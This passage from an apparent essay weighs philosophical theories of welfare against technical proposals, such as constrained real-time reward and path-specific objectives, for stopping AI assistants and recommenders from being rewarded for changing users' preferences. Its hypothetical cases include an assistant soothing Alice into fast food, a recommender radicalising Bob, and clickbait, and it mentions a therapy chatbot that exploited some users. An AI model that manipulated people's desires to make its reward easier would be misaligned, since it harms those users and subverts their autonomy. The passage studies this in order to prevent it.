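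Zinke doubts, however, that a theory concerned only with satisfied preferences can justify giving priority to the preferences people already have. The natural reasons for that priority are autonomy, identity or being the author of one's own preferences, and none of these concerns the amount of preference satisfaction.

People's desires about their own desires may not be enough to distinguish acceptable changes in desire from objectionable ones. They do separate some cases, since someone who sets out to want less usually wants that change, whereas Alice asked her assistant not to give in. But Zinke has the unsettling reply that before removing Ann's wish to be a pop star, one should first remove her wish that nobody interfere with it. If changing a preference doesn't in itself violate it, then no preference is violated at any stage. An assistant could similarly begin by persuading Alice that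 people should be relaxed about changing their minds.

Whoever changes a person's desire may also decide how hard the old desire is to satisfy. Suppose Beth's pill comes from her jailer rather than a fellow inmate. It has the same effect on her desires, so all four counting rules treat the two offers alike. But the jailer could satisfy her old desire by unlocking the door, and the pill saves the jailer from having to. An AI that gets equal reward for meeting a demand and for making it disappear is in the jailer's position whenever it could have met the demand with more effort. Its reward gives it a reason to consider which of Alice's desires it can satisfy with the least effort, whereas Alice has every reason to consider which desires would suit her.

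St. Jules's *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* examines a case in which changing someone's desires is supposed to be entirely for his benefit. The case is adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagined himself happily married and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of these and spend his days contentedly reading about science. By assumption, his lifetime well-being would rise even after subtracting the frustration of his old desires. If well-being is all that matters, forcing the pill on him would in principle be good for him, leaving aside its effects on other people and on trust.

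St. Jules thinks taking the pill would be worse for Arneson if he doesn't want it, because it is worse by the attitudes he has and would otherwise have kept. One objection is that people often neglect their future attitudes, and others can be right to take those attitudes into account. For example, a child who refuses the dentist will later be glad that somebody insisted. But the child will have those later attitudes whatever the parents do, while Arneson will come to have attitudes that favour taking the pill only if he takes it.

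A desire theorist can instead accept that the pill would benefit him but say that forcing it on him would still wrong him. The same reply could explain why one might object to what Alice's assistant does without denying that her life goes better. St. Jules finds this odd, because the rule against manipulation would then protect people from something good for them.

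## Ways to deny that induced desires make a person better off

One can resist the argument for easy desires by denying that a life goes better the more its desires are satisfied, or by claiming that it matters where a desire came from. A good reply should explain why Parfit's addict gains nothing from having and satisfying a craving every day, and why a village woman who has never had clean water, and has learned not to mind, is still badly off. It should not imply that a monk who has thought hard about his life and chosen to want little is badly off too.

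### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit's solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about someone's whole life or about a part of it considered as a whole. This changes the first premise, because satisfying most desires no longer adds anything. The addict would rather not be addicted, both before the first injection and afterwards. The wish for this morning's dose is only a *local* desire, and the addict already took such desires into account when forming the global preference. Only the regret now counts, so the drug makes each day 3 points worse instead of 7 points better. The monk does well because his life as a whole is the one he wants.

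Parfit also prefers fifty excellent years to an endless life that is barely worth living, though the endless life would contain more satisfied desire in total. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, replies by imagining a series of lives. A hundred years, each 95 per cent as good, would surely be better than the fifty, and two hundred years, each 95 per cent as good as those, would be better still. After 90 such steps, a year is about 1 per cent as good as at the start, yet most people would prefer each life to the one before it. Someone who also prefers the first life to the last has inconsistent global preferences, which cannot settle which life is better.

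Heathwood also doubts that global preferences should always take priority. People with a severe religious upbringing may disapprove of innocent pleasures that they enjoy every day, and it isn't clear that only the disapproval should count. Other people never think about their lives as a whole. The village woman may be one of them, or she may be content with the only life she knows. Either way, her global preferences do not show that she is badly off.

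The main difficulty is that an agent can induce global preferences too. The drug leaves the addict's view of addiction unchanged, but soothing changes how Alice sees her whole life. She prefers a life of dieting when she is dieting and a relaxed one when she has been soothed. Parfit compares the strength of such conflicting preferences, as he did with the party and *King Lear*. An assistant that made Alice delighted with her relaxed life would therefore count as having made her better off.

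### What a person would want if they knew more

Perhaps only informed desires count. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes a version in which what is good for people is getting what they would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the facts, except facts about what is good. The philosopher Richard Brandt similarly asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Counting only informed desires also changes the first premise, since satisfying an uninformed desire may do a person no good.

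The village woman is the best case for this view. Nussbaum's villagers became discontented after an education programme told them more, which suggests that their earlier contentment depended on ignorance. The monk keeps his simple wants if he already understands what he has given up. But the addict knows that the drug is harmless and the supply assured, and still craves it every morning. Parfit also discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man may still prefer this even if he knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics instead, and an AI that had given him this wish could satisfy it very easily.

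Informed desires may also be the wrong ones to satisfy. James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that serving it to him now, when he has no taste for it, would not benefit him. Peter Railton's version avoids this by appealing to what a person's informed self would want for their actual self. Heathwood replies that the informed self might despise the actual one and wish it ill. Requiring the informed self to want what is good for the actual self would make the theory circular, since it was supposed to define "good for".

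Information also doesn't always bring a person's possible selves into agreement. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) points out that what people would want when fully informed still depends on their character. Some wishes are conditional on lasting. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still want to be married afterwards, and he will drop the wish if he learns that he would not. Ideals don't have this condition. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he becomes dishonest and lazy. Alice's wish for health was an ideal of this kind, since she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. If both Alices knew everything about nutrition and about what the assistant had done, one might still want to diet and the other might still want a burger.

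### Desires with the wrong history

Elster's concern with how preferences form suggests one way to deny the second premise, which is to discount desires that formed in the wrong way. L. W. Sumner applies a related condition to happiness, counting people's satisfaction with their lives as welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. Such views fit all three test cases. They discount the addict's craving, which someone else caused, and the village woman's wants, which deprivation shaped, but not the monk's desires, which he shaped himself. They also exclude Alice's new contentment, because the assistant changed her without her noticing.

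Every desire has causes, so anyone who discounts desires with bad causes needs a test for which causes are bad. If the person must notice their desire changing, someone who grew up hearing folk songs at home may gain nothing from loving them. Requiring desires to come from good arguments would exclude a taste for jazz.

*The Desire Machine* considers whether a change is acceptable when it makes a person's desires fit together better. This test would rule out coming to want everything that happens, which is too abrupt to be a coherent extension of anyone's present desires. But it would rule out growing up too, since few adults' desires are a coherent extension of what they wanted at five. Coherence is also too easy to achieve. Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted his other desires well, and an assistant could lead Alice to fast food by small, coherent steps.

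Discounting also implies that satisfying the village woman's wish for a little more rice does not in itself benefit her. It seems more sensible to say that the rice does her good but that her modest wants are a poor measure of how well off she is.

Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that the focus on adaptation is a mistake, because something else always makes such preferences troubling. A man who loses a leg, gives up running and comes to love swimming has adapted to what he can get, as the village woman has, but only her case calls for a remedy. The obvious difference is that she lacks clean water. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies to Dorsey that the fault is irrationality, while noting how little philosophers agree on what the fault is. If Dorsey is right, finding out that soothing changed what Alice wanted is not enough to tell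 whether it harmed her, and we would also have to ask what she lost.

### Judging a life by the self who lives it

Bykvist sets out the conflict between possible selves as a grid of attitudes. With invented numbers, Alice's looks like this:

| | Her rating of the dieting life | Her rating of the relaxed life |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, if she keeps dieting | 2 | −8 |
| Alice, if the assistant soothes her | −1 | 6 |

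Bykvist's solution is to compare the diagonal entries of the grid, judging each life by the attitude Alice would have while living it. The dieting life scores 2 and the relaxed life 6, so the relaxed life is better for her. The horror she would feel at the relaxed life while dieting does not count, because she would not feel it while living that life.

Bykvist's view accepts the easy-desire result, with some limits. He considers only attitudes to whole lives, so the addict's morning cravings add nothing by themselves. He also assumes that these attitudes have passed whatever tests of rationality and autonomy a theory imposes. The monk's approval of his life should pass them. If the village woman's contentment also passes, her life is good for her. Comparing the 2 with the 6 also requires that the two Alices rate their lives on the same scale.

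Bykvist thinks one life can be better for a person even if she would prefer the other whichever one she led. In one of his examples, a person who leads the first of two lives rates it 0 and the second −2. If she leads the second, she rates the first 8 and the second 6. She would be indifferent to living the first life and glad to be living the second, so the second is better for her by the diagonal, which compares the ratings she gives each life while leading it. Carroll and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a case with much the same structure, in which two selves both want the system to leave them alone.

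Heathwood also accepts that induced desires can make a person better off. He imagines a billionaire who offers to move you permanently to a city you don't like, with friends and a career you don't want. A pill will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. Far more of your desires will then be satisfied. Heathwood would not even consider the offer, but he thinks the new life would be better for him. Judging it by his present desires would be a mistake, as it would be for an unfamiliar dish that he would love once he tried it. He does not think refusing is irrational, because a person may have rational aims other than their own good. Similarly, Alice could reasonably refuse to be soothed even if it would benefit her.

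Heathwood does not think Parfit's drug example refutes his view. If you strongly want the injection, know that you are getting it and still want it while it happens, he finds it hard to see how you could feel no pleasure. The harmless daily dose is then like a morning coffee, and the word "addiction" is misleading. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, adds that a desire counts only if its object genuinely appeals to the person. Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but has no interest in hearing anything. Turning on radios does him no good, and an addict who is disposed to inject but doesn't find the injection appealing gains nothing either.

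On Heathwood's view, the people in the four-week experiment who came to want a chatbot more while liking it less might benefit little from satisfying the extra desire. But the view does not exclude tastes that people really enjoy, however they acquired them. Fast food benefits Alice if it now delights her, the monk benefits from whatever appeals to him, and the village woman benefits from her small mercies.

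Heathwood also discusses when a desire has to be present for its satisfaction to count. Suppose someone has wanted for years to go skydiving on their fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. If they won't regret staying on the ground, that seems better for them, despite the earlier wish. Real-time reward similarly ignores what the person used to want. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell objects that simple versions of this view misjudge fleeting desires, and proposes taking into account a desire's average strength and how long the person has held it. A craving that the assistant produced yesterday would then count for less than Alice's old wish for health. After a few years it might count for as much, so this correction only delays the easy-desire result.

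Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, examines whether people must also be aware that a desire is satisfied in order to benefit from it. This requirement would exclude some trivial desires, such as wanting the last dinosaur to have died on a Tuesday, because nobody knows whether it did. It would not exclude Alice's desire for a burger, because she knows that she has the burger.

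### Giving earlier selves a say

A person could give weight to the ratings of several selves, as Aneri did when she compared two jobs, rather than let one self decide. On this view, the theory of welfare doesn't have to change, but the later self's satisfaction doesn't settle what to choose. If dieting Alice's ratings have weight α and soothed Alice's have weight 1 − α, the relaxed life is worth −8α + 6(1 − α). The dieting life is worth 2, because her values would stay as they are. With equal weights, the relaxed life is worth −1, so she should keep dieting.

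But the result depends on how strongly the assistant can make her feel. If soothed Alice rated the relaxed life at 96 instead of 6, dieting would score higher only if her present self had more than 90 per cent of the weight. Weighting gives the right answer about the addict, who regrets the addiction throughout, and about the monk, who has endorsed his choice from the start. It does not help with the village woman, because she has never wanted more. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in their life and good for them from another. If so, the verdict depends largely on the choice of weights.

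Requiring a person to approve of an influence both before and after it avoids the need for weights. Pettigrew discusses the worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values, which would not arise if they also had to approve beforehand. The drug fails this test both before and after, soothing Alice fails it beforehand, and the monk's training passes. The test is an attractive rule for when to influence people, but it does not show that an influence that fails it makes the person worse off.

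The test may also be too strict. Nussbaum's villagers might not have agreed beforehand to a programme that would make them angry about their water, though most people would say it did them good. An agent could also get round the test gradually. Alice might approve of relaxing her diet a little each week, both before and after each change, and within a year arrive at a diet she would have refused at the start.

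### Pleasure and other goods

One can also give up desire-satisfaction theory. Hedonists reject the first premise because they think only pleasure is good for people. Parfit made the injections neither pleasant nor painful, so on this view the injections don't benefit the addict. The monk does well if he is calm and happy. But the village woman also does well whenever she is cheerful, and an agent could raise a person's welfare by making easily provided things more enjoyable. *The Desire Machine* argues that hedonism also recommends entering the machine, because people who get everything they want feel good about it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes a similar point about Arneson's pill.

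Hedonism may not be a real alternative. Parfit thinks that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy have no distinctive feeling in common, and that both are pleasant because people want these experiences while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being euphoric and confused. *Preference-hedonism* ranks experiences by which ones a person prefers, so it implies that thinking in torment was the better state for Freud. But if an experience is good because the person wants it, an agent can improve someone's experiences by making that person want experiences it can easily provide.

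Objective list theories avoid the conclusion that induced desires make a person better off, because what is on the list does not depend on what people want. Parfit's examples of bad things include being deceived and being manipulated. The addict's injections are not on the list of good things. If health is on it, the village woman is badly off however content she is. Soothing Alice may harm her both by damaging her health and by manipulating her.

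A monk who has thought about having children and does not want any is a difficult case for a theory that lists what is good for everyone. If having children is on the list, his life is worse in that respect. Railton objects that nothing can be good for a person unless they would find it at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. An agent scored by such a list could also gain by changing people who did not want what was on it.

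Designers who applied one list to millions of people would face a further demand. Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that a public standard of welfare should, as far as is reasonable, include what each person wants and reflect how much it matters to them. This demand is hard to meet when the system can change both.

*The Desire Machine* proposes a compromise in which satisfied desires are good for people, but more so when their objects are worth wanting. Suppose Alice's wish for health and her induced craving both have a strength of 10, and their objects are worth wanting to degrees of 0.9 and 0.1. With a 20 per cent chance of recovery, the wish for health is worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.8 on average, while the craving, which is certain to be satisfied, is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. But if the craving's degree were 0.2, it would be worth 2, more than the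 wish for health. Someone has to supply these degrees, which cannot be worked out from how satisfied Alice is. Bykvist adds that if preferences are to break a tie between two equally worthwhile lives, one still has to ask which self's preferences to use.

Anyone who denies that the assistant has benefited Alice therefore needs a standard beyond her present satisfaction, such as what she would want if she were informed, how her desires formed, or what is worth wanting. Without such a standard, they have to accept, as Heathwood does, that giving people desires that are easier to satisfy can make their lives better.

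## Removing the incentive while still rewarding present satisfaction

A designer who cannot decide what is good for Alice may still be able to remove her assistant's incentive to change her. The assistant could still earn reward for satisfying her day to day, while the designer restricts which policies it may use, which effects of its actions count, or how far ahead it looks.

### Forbidding influence

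Carroll and colleagues propose *constrained real-time reward*. The agent's task is to

choose π to maximise E[ Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀),

where π₀ is the inaction policy. The score is the ordinary real-time score, but the agent may use only policies under which the person's cognitive state follows its natural evolution. It can't earn reward by changing the person, because every policy that would change them is out of bounds.

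Bob stays in his natural state if the system leaves him alone. Showing him a single conspiracy theory would move him out of that state, so the constraint excludes every policy that shows him one before the last step. At the last step, Bob, still in his natural state, would rate a conspiracy theory −100, so the system does nothing then either. Over thirty steps, the system earns 300 instead of 2,800. Diana's numbers are identical, so her trainer never nudges her and is useless as a trainer.

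(The path of cognitive states should again run one step further than the formula does. Otherwise a recommender could end every session with clickbait, because the user's disillusionment would come too late to count.)

The constraint still allows a system to serve people without changing them. If Bob's system could show him journalism that he rates at 95 and that doesn't change his views, it could do so at every step and earn 2,850. But θ includes beliefs, and real journalism changes beliefs. Read strictly, the constraint forbids telling people anything they would not have learned anyway. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it allows only inaction.

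They also suggest a rule that permits some influence. The agent may use a policy only if every self the person could become would score it at least as high as inaction. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's possible later selves would disagree about which career is better, but they would all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the agent may encourage either one. This rule no longer maximises present satisfaction, and it still allows only inaction for Bob and Diana.

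### Ignoring influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a less restrictive approach. Their agent may change people, but it calculates its reward as if it had not. They call a person's preferences *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately altering them. The method works as follows:

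1. Divide the state into a delicate part, such as the person's preferences, and everything else.
2. Choose a default policy and estimate how the preferences would develop under it.
3. For each available action, calculate the reward that would follow if everything else responded to the action but the preferences kept to their default path.
4. Take the action with the highest result.

In the causal diagram of a recommender, removing the incentive means cutting the arrow from recommendations to the user's interests while keeping the path through clicks. No path then leads from the system's decision through those interests to its reward, so it has no incentive to control them. If the default is inaction, every step is scored by Bob as he would be if the system had done nothing, so the system doesn't try to change him.

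The method also removes a less obvious incentive, which is to change what a person wants so that they behave as they originally wished. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than his target, so he drinks one. An agent scored by his original wish can get him to drink two by frightening him into aiming for three. Under a path-specific objective, the agent gains nothing by doing this, because the objective also uses his default target to calculate how much he drinks. For the same reason, Alice's assistant would not be rewarded for keeping her anxious so that she chose salads.

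Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path would give 10, but a person is standing in the short path. The agent can push them into a river, and an ordinary agent does. A path-specific objective treats the person as still standing there, which makes the short path worth nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

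Farquhar and colleagues think this responsiveness is often desirable, but it can also make an accident's effects permanent. In one version, the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person in by mistake and then uses the short path. Suppose Bob's system likewise converted him by accident, and its default was that his preferences stay as they are now. It would then take his changed preferences as its starting point and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

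### Side effects that remain

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where population-based training copies the most accurate recommenders. They treated users' interests as delicate but not users' loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. Their change was to the score that decides which recommenders to copy. It now measured accuracy as if users' interests had followed a default path. They tried three defaults:

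- interests stay at their starting values;
- interests develop as they would under random recommendations;
- each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. The interests still drifted because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing each user the same topic. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, context swapping, slowed the drift at first by slowing learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift increased.

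Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the person is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people meet influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because seven weeks of its algorithmic feed shifted some users' opinions, possibly as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the content a person finds most interesting may happen to radicalise them. It is hard to see what would prove that people are stable, though one such case is enough to disprove it.

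Ignoring an effect can make it worse. In the clickbait example, a trusting user gives 5 for news and 8 for clickbait, and a disillusioned user never gives more than 1. If a path-specific objective treats trust as delicate, it scores every step as though the user still trusted the recommender. Ten pieces of clickbait then count as 80 and ten news items as 50, so the recommender always shows clickbait. The real user would give those ten pieces of clickbait at most 17 in total. An ordinary recommender with a long horizon would have shown news.

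### How the person would have changed anyway

Both remedies need a baseline. The constraint compares the person's path with the path they would have taken if the system did nothing, and a path-specific objective needs a default path for the person's preferences.

Somebody has to choose the baseline for comparison. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational system may be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They also note that a no-intervention baseline suits efforts to limit manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where leaving people on their present path harms them.

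The designer then has to estimate the baseline. A platform can randomly withhold its recommender from some users and see how their preferences change on average. But a path-specific objective needs more than this average. Suppose a video leads someone to follow a new account. Following it gives the recommender more to show them and also gradually changes what they want. The objective should count only the first effect, so the designer must work out how this person would respond to the new account if following it had not changed them. Nobody can put a person in that condition. Farquhar and colleagues point to a proof that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single step, although a designer can estimate them with a simulation or further assumptions.

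Even the simpler question of whether someone's preferences have changed is hard to answer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within about two weeks. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the presentation shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

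When shown the same comparison again, people changed their answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Statistical models fitted to a person's separate sessions also agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

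This variation can easily hide an agent's influence on one person. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a hard case 85 per cent of the time, and an agent lowers this to 80 per cent. A researcher would need about 900 answers from before the change and 900 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Even then, the result would not show that the agent had caused the change. Averaging over many users makes small effects easier to detect, but an average can hide a system that exploits one user in fifty, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did.

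The kidney study lasted only days and used laypeople's judgements about imaginary patients, so it does not show how much people's wants would drift over a year. The repeated questions may also have changed how people decided, so measuring a baseline can disturb it.

A designer might avoid all this by assuming that preferences stay as they are, but this has a cost too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate of the user's values and their actual values. Its influence pulls the user towards that estimate with strength α. Experience pulls the user with strength w towards values that suit their circumstances. If those circumstances drift at a steady speed v, and one leaves out social influence and chance,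 the rules imply that the user ends up behind them by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, the user lags five times as far behind as they would without the assistant. If λ is 0, the estimate never changes and the user falls further and further behind. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour assistants that adapt. They assumed that users are pulled towards the assistant's estimate and did not measure this in real users. Faster updating also allows the assistant's influence on the user to affect its estimate, which a fixed model was meant to prevent.

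### Shorter horizons

Shortening the horizon needs no baseline. It stops influence that is slow or costly at first, but leaves influence that pays at once, side effects, and the exploitation of people who have already changed. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for several cases, including the man who would dislike being a poet:

| Case | Influence forbidden | Scored by the wants the person would have had anyway | Only the next step counts |
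|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone unless he already believes |
| Diana | Leaves her tired | Leaves her tired | Leaves her tired, but nudges her if she is already energised |
| Would-be poet | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Pushes him into poetry |
| Clickbait | Shows news | Shows clickbait | Shows clickbait to users who still trust it |

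A path-specific objective gives the results in the third column. It pushes the poet because it scores his new life by his old ambition.

An agent with a short horizon gets no credit for slow benefits, such as a language course that becomes rewarding after three months. The horizon must stay short throughout development, because repeated retraining or selection between versions can lengthen it.

### Better signals of what people want

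A designer can also replace clicks with surveys or other considered judgements. This avoids rewarding behaviour that people don't endorse. For example, if a recommender is scored by whether users want more posts like the one they just saw, provoking them into replies they regret doesn't raise its score.

A better signal of what people endorse doesn't remove the gain from changing what they endorse. In the real-time objective, it makes R_θₜ more accurate, but the agent still affects θₜ. A perfect survey would give Bob's system the same scores it already has, and converting him would still score highest.

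The wording of a question can also influence the people who answer it. In a classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the figures were equivalent. An agent that worded its own surveys could gain from such effects, so the designer should set the wording and keep it constant.

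A cheaper signal is the extra click for showing disinterest in Shirali's model of impulsive viewers. Without such a button, they can steer the recommender only by refusing videos. Suppose a user values a rewarding video at 8 and a tempting one at 6, but the tempting one holds them three times as long. If most other users really do prefer the tempting kind, the recommender offers it first. By refusing it once, this user gives up 6 now and gets videos worth 8 from then on. If they discount later videos by γ, refusing is better when

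8γ/(1 − γ) > 6/(1 − γ),

so γ must exceed 0.75. Measured as 1/(1 − γ), the user must look more than four videos ahead.

Now suppose pressing the button takes half a point of effort. The user can press it and still watch just under a third of the tempting videos, since at that rate they earn the recommender less viewing time than rewarding ones. Steering is now a smaller sacrifice, and the user needs to look only 3.25 videos ahead. The button helps less when the temptation is stronger. If the tempting video held the user ten times as long as the rewarding one, the button would reduce the requirement only from 4 videos to 3.95.

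Shirali assumes that a user's interests stay fixed during a session. The button therefore helps people communicate what they want, but it does not protect those wants from being changed. Once Bob believed in conspiracy theories, he would have no reason to press the button when one appeared.

### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should govern preference change directly, an approach they call *Constructive Alignment*. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, of which satisfied preferences are only a part. It must also meet five conditions:

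- *inner coherence*: the person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values should not conflict too much;
- *reflective endorsement*: at the end, the person should approve of what happened;
- *bounded influence*: their preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline path;
- *epistemic integrity*: factual errors that shape their preferences should not grow;
- *empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

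The fourth condition can separate Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. To apply this condition, the designer has to specify which beliefs are false, and Bob's and Diana's scores don't contain that information.

Kanwal and Tran's version of the third condition has a gap because it compares the person's average expected preferences under the two policies. Suppose political opinion runs from −1 to 1 and someone would have stayed at 0. A system equally likely to push them to either extreme would leave the average at 0 and meet the condition. Carroll and colleagues' constraint would catch this because it compares whole distributions.

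Alice is a harder case. As long as she cares about her health, her wish for fast food conflicts with her longer-term goals. Soothing her ends that conflict and so improves her inner coherence. It also passes reflective endorsement, because Kanwal and Tran use the person's preferences at the end of the interaction, and Alice is content once soothed. If the assistant tells her nothing false, epistemic integrity doesn't rule out soothing her either. A limit on influence could, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how large the limit should be and how to measure the change.
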